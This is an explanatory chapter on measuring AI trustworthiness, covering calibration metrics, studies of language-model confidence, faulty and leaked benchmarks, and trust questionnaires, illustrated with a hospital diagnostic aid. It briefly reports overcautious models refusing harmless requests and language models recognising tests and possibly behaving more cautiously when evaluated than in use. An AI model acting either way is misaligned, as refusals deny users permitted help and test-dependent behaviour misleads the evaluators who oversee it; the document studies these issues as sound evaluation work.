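Knowing a system's accuracy on each type of case helps a user when she can tell which type she has. Often she can't, so it would help if the system indicated which answers were doubtful. Many systems give a confidence score with each answer. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system falls short of this. The evaluator sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

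*ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|*

Suppose a system gives 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

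The ECE is 0.05 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.09, so the stated confidence is off by 9 percentage points on average. The biggest gap is in the smallest group, where a user who took "0.5" to mean even odds would expect 10 of the 20 answers to be wrong, but 14 are.

ECE doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, so evaluators often also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus overall accuracy. Here it is 0.76 − 0.67 = 0.09, the same as the ECE, because confidence exceeds accuracy in every group. The two measures differ when a system is overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others. If a system gave 50 answers at 0.9 confidence with 40 right, and 50 at 0.5 with 30 right, its average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.7. Its overconfidence would be zero, but its ECE would be 0.1. An evaluator who put all 100 answers in a single group would get an ECE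 of zero as well, so ECE depends partly on how she groups the answers.

A low ECE can also be useless to the user. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system has an ECE of zero if it reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. In the 100-answer example, it would report 0.67 every time, which would not help the user find the 33 errors.

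The Brier score penalises this. For each answer, the evaluator takes the stated confidence, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. The system in the table scores 0.198, while the system that always reports 0.67 scores 0.221, even though its ECE is perfect. But the Brier score also falls when a system gets more answers right, so it does not measure calibration alone. An evaluator who wants to know whether users can act on a stated confidence should report the ECE, the Brier score and the table.

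### What language models' confidence is worth

Several recent studies asked language models to state their confidence and compared it with their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

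That nine-point gap combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern people also tend to show. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues had the models guess a person's age at death from their sex and a minimum age, and state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age. They calculated the true probability from US life tables. When the margin was one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, against a true probability of 9.6%. When it was 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, against 92.0%.

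This matters when a buyer relies on someone else's calibration test. A model that looks well calibrated on questions of medium difficulty may be badly overconfident on the hospital's hard cases, where a doctor most wants a warning. However, Michael and colleagues found a large difference between types of model. On the age questions, the correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for five models that vendors marketed as reasoning models, and 0.48 for the other six.

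*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a current benchmark for this one part of trustworthiness. The researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private, and gave them to 15 models. The questions are split equally among spatial reasoning, precise mathematics, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. If a model refused, the researchers scored the refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence.

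Someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367, although it was among Google's newer models. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The volunteer answered only 70.5% of questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but nearly matched its Brier score by judging better when to doubt an answer.

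Many refusals occurred because models declined to reproduce copyrighted text, so those models' scores partly reflect a copyright policy. On the "unknowable" questions, strong models gave 25% as their confidence but were right far more often, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe as underconfidence. The gap may also mean that some wrong options were easier to rule out than the researchers intended. One volunteer also cannot represent people in general.

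Part of the overconfidence seems to come from how developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. They measured confidence by the probabilities that the models assigned to the possible answers. After tuning, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22.

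They also placed the same answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. Presenting the model's answer as the user's suggestion therefore improved calibration with only a change to the prompt. Because two testers can get quite different results from the same model by wording the question differently, calibration figures need to be reported with the prompt used.

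Small models can be much worse at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. But in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the output to match that signal lowered the calibration error. This requires reading the model's internal activity, which a developer can do but a hospital that buys access to a closed model usually can't.

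### Assurances built into the machine

A machine's stated confidence is one kind of assurance. In their 2019 survey of algorithmic assurances, Brett Israelsen and Nisar Ahmed use the term for any property or behaviour of an intelligent machine that raises or lowers a user's trust. This includes warning lights, explanations and plots of predicted error, as well as cues that nobody designed, such as a shaking robot arm. By this definition an assurance need not be accurate, so the evaluator has to check whether it changes when the machine's reliability does.

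Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues developed one assurance in detail for machines that plan actions under uncertainty. Factorized machine self-confidence breaks the machine's estimate of its own prospects into five parts. For a delivery drone they would be:

1. **Interpretation of the task.** Does the goal the drone is pursuing match what the operator asked for?
2. **Validity of the model.** Does the drone's model of wind, terrain and battery fit the place where it will fly?
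3. **Quality of the solver.** Can its planning method find a good route for a problem this hard?
4. **Expected outcome.** If the model and the plan are sound, how good are the likely results?
5. **Past history.** How did it do on similar deliveries?

The fourth part is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the drone simulates its route 100 times. In 80 runs it gets home with 10 minutes of battery left, and in 20 it falls 5 minutes short. The average surplus over all runs is 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes, and the average shortfall is 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute. One simple score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is their difference divided by their sum, here (8 − 1) ÷ (8 + 1) = 0.78. If the operator requires an 8-minute reserve, the surplus shrinks to 1.6 minutes, the shortfall grows to 2.6, and the score falls to −0.24, which makes the same route a poor choice for this operator.

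Designers score the solver by comparing its results on practice problems with those of a slower but better planning method. They then fit a statistical model that predicts the difference for new problems, so the drone doesn't have to run the slow method before each flight.

Separate scores are useful because they point to different remedies. If the solver score is low, the drone may need more time to plan, while a low model score may be a reason to check the weather. Separate scores also expose a weakness in the 0.78. If the drone's model leaves out a strong headwind, all 100 simulations do too, and the expected outcome looks better than it is. Only the model score could reveal this, but it is much harder to calculate because a machine can't directly measure what its model omits. Evaluators should test the model score by putting the machine in conditions its designers did not plan for and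 seeing whether the score drops.

### Reporting to the people who rely on it

Test results and assurances have to reach people with different needs. Razin and Alexander give the example of a developer's tester, who needs to see how the algorithm works, and an operator, who mostly needs to know what the system is for and when it can be expected to work. The public may care more about whether the system is fair. A single long report would suit the tester better than the operator or the public.

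For the radiologists, the hospital could fit the most important results on a card:

- The aid misses about 3 tumours in 10.
- On portable scans it is wrong about 1 time in 4.
- When it states 90% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time.
- Nobody has tested it on children.

The third line borrows the figures from the calibration example. Each line tells a radiologist when to look harder, which "92% accurate" does not.

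Explanations do not always help operators. Razin and Alexander cite research in which explanations added to operators' workload or confused them, and other work suggesting that the mere appearance of transparency can reassure people who don't examine the content. A vendor could exploit this with an explanation panel that has little to do with how the system reached its answer. The hospital should check that each explanation is accurate before asking whether doctors like it.

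### Faulty and leaked tests

Even popular tests can have faults that make a machine's score unreliable. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects that developers widely used to report their models' coding ability. Engineers had already reviewed it once to remove faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second review of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138. For example, some tests required a function to have a particular name that was not in the problem description, so correct solutions failed.

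The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had struggled with, which are more likely than average to be faulty. But that is still about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If none of them could be passed without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, and some of that apparent slowdown may have been because few solvable problems were left.

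Leaks, by contrast, raise scores. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash and found that all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, which had evidently been in their training data. Faulty tests could therefore lower a model's score while leaked answers raise it, and the total does not show which effect is larger.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

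One remedy is to keep the test secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that grades models on data they have not seen. The programme will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy makes leaks less likely, but it does not fix faulty questions and it stops outsiders from finding them, so independent reviewers need access to the test. A simpler option for a hospital is to use its own recent scans, which no vendor has trained on, and have two radiologists check the disputed answers.

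### Models that recognise a test

Test results predict a system's behaviour in use only if it behaves the same way when tested. Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92.

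A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and the risk that it will behave differently is a minor concern for an aid that only classifies scans. The risk is more serious for properties such as safety and honesty, where a model could answer cautiously in tests and carelessly elsewhere. Evaluators can reduce it by building tests from real requests and by comparing test results with records of use after deployment. If a chatbot refuses 95% of dangerous requests in testing but 70% of similar ones in its logs, the logs are better evidence of how it behaves in use.

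### Criteria that conflict

Improving one property can worsen another. NIST notes that techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and that accuracy may trade off against interpretability. *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem when it tested 16 language models for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Some models were so cautious that they refused harmless requests. A safety test that counted only refusals of harmful requests would have given those models high scores.

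Combining the properties into a single trustworthiness score would hide such conflicts in the choice of weights. Suppose one version of the aid is 92% accurate and another is 89% accurate but stores no patient data. Which version scores higher depends on how much weight privacy gets. The hospital can avoid arguing about weights by setting a minimum for each property before it sees any results. That may leave it with no acceptable version or with several, and in either case people have to choose. NIST states that analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it.

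### Scores that users never see

A hospital can do all of this well without changing how much its doctors trust the aid. If the 76% result on portable scans stays in a procurement file, a doctor who has mostly seen the aid succeed on fixed scans will keep trusting it too much on portable ones. Her trust would not be warranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense, because the aid's weakness on those scans does not affect how much she trusts it.

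The test is still worth doing because it can keep a bad product out of the hospital. If the hospital does buy a product, the results should appear where the doctor makes the decision. For example, each portable scan could have a note beside it that the aid is wrong on about one in four such scans.

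## Measuring reported trust with questionnaires

The hospital can ask its doctors how far they trust the diagnostic aid. Trust is an attitude, so asking people about it makes sense. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. But a rating of 5.8 out of 7 means little unless we know what the questions were and how people answer them about good and bad machines.

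### How researchers build and check a scale

A trust scale is a set of statements, or items, that people rate, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7. Using several items limits the effect of misreading any one of them, which people may do. Agreement with "The system is deceptive" indicates lower trust, so researchers reverse the ratings for such items before averaging. On a 7-point scale, a rating of 2 becomes 6.

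Researchers then check how the scale behaves. The table illustrates the main checks with the diagnostic aid.

| Check | What researchers look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together | Ratings of "reliable" and "dependable" move together, but ratings of "sincere" vary separately, which suggests two factors |
| Internal consistency | Similar answers to items about the same thing | Doctors who feel confident in the aid also call it reliable |
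| Sensitivity | Scores that change when the machine does | Scores fall when doctors use a version that makes twice as many errors |
| Convergent validity | A correlation with related measures | Doctors who trust machines in general score higher |
| Divergent validity | Little correlation with unrelated measures | Fast and slow readers score about the same |
| Predictive validity | Scores that forecast what trust should influence | Doctors with high scores accept more of the aid's outputs the next month |

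The usual statistic for internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. If the items vary by similar amounts, alpha depends only on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between pairs of items, *r*:

*alpha = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Five items with an average correlation of 0.75 have an alpha of 3.75 ÷ 4, or 0.94. But a high alpha does not prove that the items measure one thing. Suppose a scale has seven items about trust and five about distrust. After the distrust items are reverse-scored, items correlate at 0.7 within each group and 0.3 between the groups. The average over all 66 pairs is 0.49, which still gives an alpha of 0.92.

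### The Trust in Automation Scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the field's most widely used scale in 2000. They took words linked to trust in machines, grouped similar ones using a statistical method called cluster analysis, and drew 12 items from the two resulting clusters. Seven are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers also call the scale the Trust between People and Automation scale and the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, so readers may not realise that two papers used the same questions.

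The scale tends to produce overly positive answers, according to *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a 2019 examination of the scale by Gutzwiller and colleagues, who called this problem "positive bias". The scale has more favourable than unfavourable items, but that could explain only a little of the bias. Someone who agreed with all 12 items, rating each 6, would score 4.3 after the unfavourable items were reversed, against a midpoint of 4.

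Positive bias distorts comparisons less than single scores. If everyone's score is half a point too high, the hospital can still tell which of two versions of the aid its doctors trust more, but a score of 5.8 overstates how much they trust it.

### Testing the scale on AI

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath et al., 2025) tested the scale on AI in two studies, each with 270 people in the United States. Participants read a short written scenario about one AI system. In the first study, this was a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app. The system performed either well or badly. The second study replaced the diagnosis app with a flight-booking app and varied the system's integrity instead of its performance. Integrity meant whether the system operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. Participants then rated the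 12 items and said whether they would follow the system's recommendation.

The researchers expressed the effect of each change as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

| System | High v. low performance | High v. low integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Virtual assistant | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Medical diagnosis app | 1.9 | not tested |
| Flight-booking app | not tested | 1.5 |

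These effects are very large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.9 means the average reader of the favourable vignette reported more trust than about 97% of readers of the unfavourable one. The scale can therefore separate a clearly good system from a clearly bad one. The doctors' task is harder, because they would have to notice over weeks of use that the aid does worse on portable scans.

People's tendency to trust other people had little connection with their trust in the AI systems. Their tendency to trust machines predicted that trust better, although in the first study it did so consistently only for systems that performed well. McGrath and colleagues suggest that when a machine performs badly, people's expectations of perfection may matter more than their general tendency to trust machines.

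The researchers also tried to predict whether people intended to use each system. They started with age, gender and education, then added the two tendencies to trust and which version of the vignette each person had read. In the second study, these factors explained between 30% and 55% of the variation in intentions. After the researchers added the trust score, the models explained more than 70% for every system in both studies.

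Participants rated "I would follow the system's recommendation" soon after the trust items, also on a 7-point scale. They had only a vignette to go on, so one overall impression could have produced both sets of answers, which would weaken the evidence that trust scores predict use. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions, and call for studies that measure behaviour.

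### A three-item version

Twelve items take too long to answer repeatedly during a task, so McGrath and colleagues used the data from both studies to choose a few, favouring those that correlated strongly with the rest of the scale and with intentions to use the system. The resulting Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS) has three items, which cover whether people are confident in the AI assistant, consider it reliable and can trust it.

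The researchers tested the short scale on new participants, 182 in a study that varied the assistant's performance and 180 in one that varied its integrity. Half of the vignettes in each study described a trustworthy assistant, and participants answered either the full scale or the short one. Both scales distinguished these vignettes from the rest in each study. In the performance study, the short scale predicted intentions almost as well as the full one (standardised coefficients of 0.75 and 0.83), and in the integrity study it predicted them slightly better. It probably helped that the researchers had chosen the items partly for their correlation with intentions.

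The short scale's alpha was 0.97. By the formula above, that implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between items, so respondents are answering nearly the same question three times. The scale is fine for tracking a general level of trust but poor at showing why trust changed. Scores fell when the assistant was unfair, even though none of the items concerns integrity, so a hospital that saw its doctors' scores drop would have to ask them why.

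### One attitude or two

All three items in the short version are favourable. Omitting the unfavourable ones loses no information if distrust is simply low trust, as Jian and colleagues concluded from the strong negative correlation between the two sets of ratings. However, most later studies have found two factors, including those by Spain and colleagues on automation in 2008 and Perrig and colleagues on AI in 2023. McGrath and colleagues also found two, although one item fitted both factors in their first study. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI after observing interactions with it. A one-factor model fitted the ratings poorly, while a model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted acceptably.

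There are theoretical reasons to expect trust and distrust to be separate attitudes. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust lets people disregard possible bad outcomes, while distrust leads them to take precautions. A doctor could expect the aid to find most tumours and still check every scan out of worry about those it might miss.

But the second factor may come from the wording. Every distrust item in this scale is unfavourable, and people may answer unfavourable items differently because they misread them or tend to agree with any statement. McGrath and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. For the respondent who rated all 12 items 6, we cannot tell from her answers whether she both trusts and distrusts the system or stopped reading.

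McGrath and colleagues cite the scale's high internal consistency as evidence that its items measure a similar construct. This is weak evidence because, as the calculation above shows, two fairly separate sets of items can also produce an alpha of 0.92. A better test would be whether distrust predicts something that trust does not, such as how often doctors ask for a second opinion. Until this is settled, evaluators can report separate averages for the favourable and unfavourable items alongside the total. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report distrust.

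### Performance and moral trust

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) divides trust by the qualities people see in a machine. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe how they built it to cover humans, robots and animals. They expected two kinds of trust, one about capability and one about moral character. To test this, they had people place 62 words on a line between the two kinds, and found four groups: capable, reliable, ethical and sincere.

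A later study tested whether benevolence was a fifth quality. Ninety-two people sorted 41 terms into two to six unlabelled groups, then named the groups. Of these participants, 74% made at least four groups, although fewer would have been easier. The most common names were "moral", "competent", "honest", "dependable" and "caring". The current version of the measure has four items for each of five qualities. Reliable and competent belong to performance, while ethical, transparent and benevolent belong to morality.

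People make fewer distinctions when they rate an actual machine. Malle and Ullman report that scores on the five parts tend to correlate highly, often above 0.5, and that factor analyses usually find only the two broad groups. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an 11-item Trust in AI Scale, which Choung and colleagues based on Mayer's ability, benevolence and integrity. In that study, the benevolence and integrity factors correlated at 0.966, so the researchers merged them. People may understand the difference between a kind machine and an honest one without believing that any particular machine is one but not the other.

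A questionnaire's subscales can still be useful when their scores are highly correlated. In an experiment by Ullman, information about an agent's kindness changed its benevolence score more than its other scores. An evaluator who plans to change one quality of a machine therefore has reason to measure that quality separately.

The MDMT also lets respondents answer "Does Not Fit", which they do more often for simpler robots, especially on moral items. This option accommodates people who agree with the philosophers that a machine can't be sincere, but it leaves them out of the average. If 60 of 100 doctors choose "Does Not Fit" for sincerity, the average covers only the 40 who think the aid can be sincere, so a report should also give the share who chose "Does Not Fit".

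### A scale for AI health advice

Kopka and colleagues argue that most trust scales measure perceived trustworthiness when they should measure trust. Someone with a sudden pain who asks a chatbot for advice may know nothing about its developer or training data, and may follow the advice while doubting the chatbot. Their Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) scale therefore measures trust in one particular piece of advice. It has five trust items, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and five distrust items, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks".

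OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model wrote 60 candidate items from the researchers' definitions, and an automated procedure reduced them to 28 by removing near-duplicates and unstable items. Ten experts then judged which were relevant, and the researchers kept 10 items. Thirty members of the public checked that these were clear.

In the main study, 385 people in the UK each read about a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. They then read AI-generated advice, chose again and filled in the questionnaires. Kopka and colleagues measured reliance by whether people switched to the advice, counting only the 146 whose first choice had differed from it.

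| Measure | Correlation with switching | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust items | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| TAIGHA distrust items | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| Jian scale | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| General propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure explains in another. The TAIGHA trust items explain about 12% of the variation in switching, and the Jian scale explains about 6%. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, the Jian scale helped explain more than 70% of the variation in intentions. The two results come from different tasks, and correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be lower, but the gap is too large to treat intentions as a substitute for behaviour.

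Kopka and colleagues conclude that a scale written for one context explains behaviour in that context better than a general scale does. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The TAIGHA and Jian scales correlated at 0.67 in the full sample. If that also holds for these 146 people, a standard test of the difference between 0.35 and 0.24 gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Participants also rated their trust after making their final choice, which may have influenced their ratings, since people who have just followed advice have a reason to say they feel good about relying on it.

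Studies where trust is a secondary concern can use a four-item version, with two items on trust and two on distrust. It correlates at 0.96 with the full trust scale, and its trust items have the same 0.35 correlation with switching.

### A scale for language models

De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI), a scale for language models in general, in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*. They borrowed the management researcher Daniel McAllister's distinction between affective trust, which rests on feelings towards someone, and cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of competence. After testing eight items on respondents simulated by GPT-4, they surveyed 1,000 Americans and kept six items, grouped as "closeness" and "reliance". The "reliance" items measure respondents' opinions and do not record whether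 they acted on a model's output.

The evidence for two factors is also weak. Some statistics supported a single factor, and De Duro and colleagues chose two partly because their theory predicted two. In the final test, the factors correlated at 0.94.

Users of language models scored 14.55 on average, and people who had never used one scored 7.42, on a scale whose lowest possible total is 6. De Duro and colleagues interpret this as lower trust among non-users, but the scale partly measures use. One item is about spending plenty of time improving prompts, and someone who has never written a prompt has to disagree with it, however much they trust the technology.

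Another item reads "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". Agreement raises the trust score, although keeping the last word sounds like caution, so a doctor who checks every output could score higher for saying so. De Duro and colleagues noticed the problem and suggest that people responded mainly to the opening clause. *Talk2AI* (2026) gave the scale to 336 people and still scored agreement with a similar sentence as high trust.

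### Choosing what to ask, and when

Evaluators first have to decide whether to measure a person's general disposition to trust machines or a state, meaning trust in one system or one piece of its output at a particular time. In Kopka and colleagues' study, participants' general propensity to trust technology was almost unrelated to whether they followed the advice, so a disposition scale is a poor way to judge a product. It is more useful for comparing groups. If night-shift doctors rate an aid higher than day-shift doctors do, a disposition scale can help show whether the night-shift doctors rate all machines higher.

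A scale's name is not a reliable guide to whether it measures a general propensity to trust or trust in a particular system. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes the nine-item Human-Computer Trust Scale as a measure of propensity to trust, but the scale's items name a particular system.

The number of items needed depends on how specific the question is. Scharowski and colleagues warn against single questions, which researchers often write for one study without testing them. Malle and Ullman think one item may be enough if it names what the machine is trusted to do. The hospital would learn more about trust in the aid where it is known to be weak by asking "How far do you trust the aid to find tumours on portable scans?" than by using 12 statements about the system as a whole. It couldn't compare the answers with results from other studies, so it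 might ask the S-TIAS items as well.

The meaning of a trust rating depends on when it is given. Ratings given before people use a system cannot draw on experience with it. Questions asked during use interrupt the work and may make people think about trust more than they otherwise would, so researchers usually give the full Jian scale at the end of a task. But a doctor whose trust fell sharply after the system missed a tumour and then recovered might give the same final rating as one whose trust never changed. Short scales, including a 10-item version of the MDMT, make it practical to ask repeatedly. An evaluator could test whether making a decision influences the rating that follows by having half the participants rate the advice before they decide and half afterwards.

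### Altered items and overlapping names

Researchers often change a scale's wording to suit their study. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the original questionnaires, for example by changing "the system is dependable" to "the artificial intelligence is dependable". Even a small change may matter, because the term used for a technology affects how people judge it, but few researchers check the scale again after changing it.

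*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) is an exception. The researchers took items from a scale about technology for legal advice, rewrote them for AI health information and confirmed that the items still fitted together. That check supports using the new scale within the study, but it does not make the scores comparable with those for legal advice.

Converting a trust score to a percentage can also mislead. *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (2026) adapted eight items about trust in chatbots and converted the total to a percentage. On a 5-point scale that runs from 0% to 100%, someone who answers 4 to every item scores 75%. A reader could mistake this for the person's estimate that the chatbot will be right three times in four.

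There are also too many scales and too many names for what they measure. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2021 review that counted 30 scales of trust in technology, besides numerous single questions. Yosef Razin and Karen Feigh call the wider problem construct proliferation. In a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, they tried to reduce it by mapping the terms in one questionnaire to those in others. Such a map is necessary because terms are used inconsistently even among the instruments above. "Reliance" is an attitude in TILLMI and a behaviour in Kopka and colleagues' study. Malle and Ullman call the MDMT a measure of trust in its title and a measure of perceived trustworthiness in their description. A review that averaged results by label would combine measures of different things, so evaluators need to read the questionnaire items before they compare two findings.

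### Imagined machines and different countries

Much of this evidence comes from people who never used the machine they rated. McGrath and colleagues' participants read vignettes, and those in Beltrão and colleagues' studies watched short videos. Participants in the health study, which drew on real patient cases, answered questions about someone else's symptoms. These participants had little at stake, which matters if trust is defined as an attitude under vulnerability. McGrath and colleagues ran a pilot to confirm that readers saw some risk in the vignettes, but the risk was to an imaginary patient rather than to the readers themselves.

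Vignettes let researchers vary one property at a time and study responses to bad advice without giving it to people with real symptoms, which would be unethical. They suit early tests of a scale, but a hospital that wants to know what its doctors think of an aid should ask them after they have worked with it.

Comparisons between countries also require a check for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of trust give the same answers wherever they live. Suppose doctors in two countries trust the aid equally, but those in one avoid the ends of any scale. Their average might be 5.2 instead of 5.8 because of that habit alone. Finding the same factors in both countries wouldn't rule this out, because the items could correlate in the same way even if everyone in one country gave lower answers. Kopka and colleagues tested TAIGHA only in the UK and say it needs checking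 elsewhere. The Human-Computer Trust Scale has partial invariance across countries, which Beltrão and colleagues consider enough for studying relationships between variables.

People in different groups may also come to trust for different reasons. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) introduced a questionnaire about trust in language models used for emotional support. It found that how trust forms varied with gender, age, education, socioeconomic status and region. Two groups could therefore have the same average score for different reasons, and a design change that raises trust in one might have no effect in the other.

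### Whether a score can be too high

Beltrão and colleagues tried to determine how much trust is enough. They surveyed 711 people about police use of facial recognition and 227 about its use for payment. Participants watched a video about the technology, answered the Human-Computer Trust Scale and chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely".

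Some neighbouring descriptions went with similar scores, so the researchers merged the seven groups into four. They calculated each group's average and a 95% confidence interval around it. They treated the lowest group as a sign of undertrust and the highest as a sign of overtrust, then used the edges of those groups' intervals as limits:

| Average score, from 1 to 5 | Interpretation |
|---|---|
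| 2.30 or less | Undertrust |
| 2.31 to 3.60 | Adequate trust |
| 3.61 or more | Overtrust |

The limits are a poor guide to individuals, because a confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know a group's average and gives little information about how much its members differ. In the police study, the group who trusted the system completely averaged 3.68, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, estimated from the published standard error. If the scores follow a bell curve, more than four in ten of that group fell below the overtrust limit, and about one in six of those who trusted the system only moderately fell above it.

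A deeper problem is that the calculation does not measure the machine itself. A payment system that almost never fails and one that fails every tenth time would have the same limits. A score of 4 would count as overtrust in either system, and a score of 3 as adequate trust. The scale also includes items on risk and legal protection, so a new privacy law could move a user from adequate trust to overtrust even if the system did not change.

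Beltrão and colleagues offer the ranges as a starting point for interpretation. They warn that the choice of limits was subjective and note that they studied only two similar technologies. They are right that the highest score should not be the goal, although complete trust is a mistake only if the system doesn't deserve it.

A low trust score is not always a problem either. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, describes a study of 800 internet users in Israel by Klein-Avraham and colleagues. Participants who knew more about AI's place in society and about the nature of knowledge trusted generative AI less. A developer who saw only the trust scores might try to reassure these participants without realizing that they were better informed.

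As with the translation tool, an expected success rate is easier to check than a rating. If the doctors expected 90 of the aid's next 100 answers on portable scans to be right, the hospital could compare that with the 76 correct answers per 100 it found in testing and conclude that they expect too much.

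## Measuring trust from behaviour and body signals

A hospital that doubts its questionnaires can instead record whether doctors follow the aid and how often they check it, or fit sensors to their heads and hands. A review by Patton and Wickens found that, across people, reported trust in a machine correlates only weakly with dependence on it. Behavioural and sensor records can therefore add information that ratings leave out. These records don't measure trust directly either, so each needs an argument linking it to the doctor's attitude.

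### When the advice appears

The first design choice is when to show the doctor the aid's answer. In a judge-advisor design, she answers alone, then sees the advice and may revise her answer. If she records "no tumour" and changes it to "tumour" after seeing that the aid disagrees, the hospital has good evidence that the advice influenced her. Kopka and colleagues used this design in their study of health advice.

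If the aid's answer is on the screen from the start, the hospital records only the doctor's final answer. When the two match, the doctor may have followed the aid or seen the tumour herself. Comparing aided doctors with unaided ones helps a little. Suppose that, on scans the aid marks as showing a tumour, unaided doctors report one 30% of the time and aided doctors 50% of the time. The advice raised that share by about 20 percentage points, but the hospital can't tell which doctors it influenced.

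The judge-advisor design has drawbacks too. Some doctors may defend an answer once they have recorded it, and others may be careless with a first answer they know they can change. The design also takes longer, and it differs from ordinary work if the aid normally marks the scan before anyone looks at it. It can't be used for decisions that leave no time to answer twice, such as whether to brake.

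### Agreement and switching

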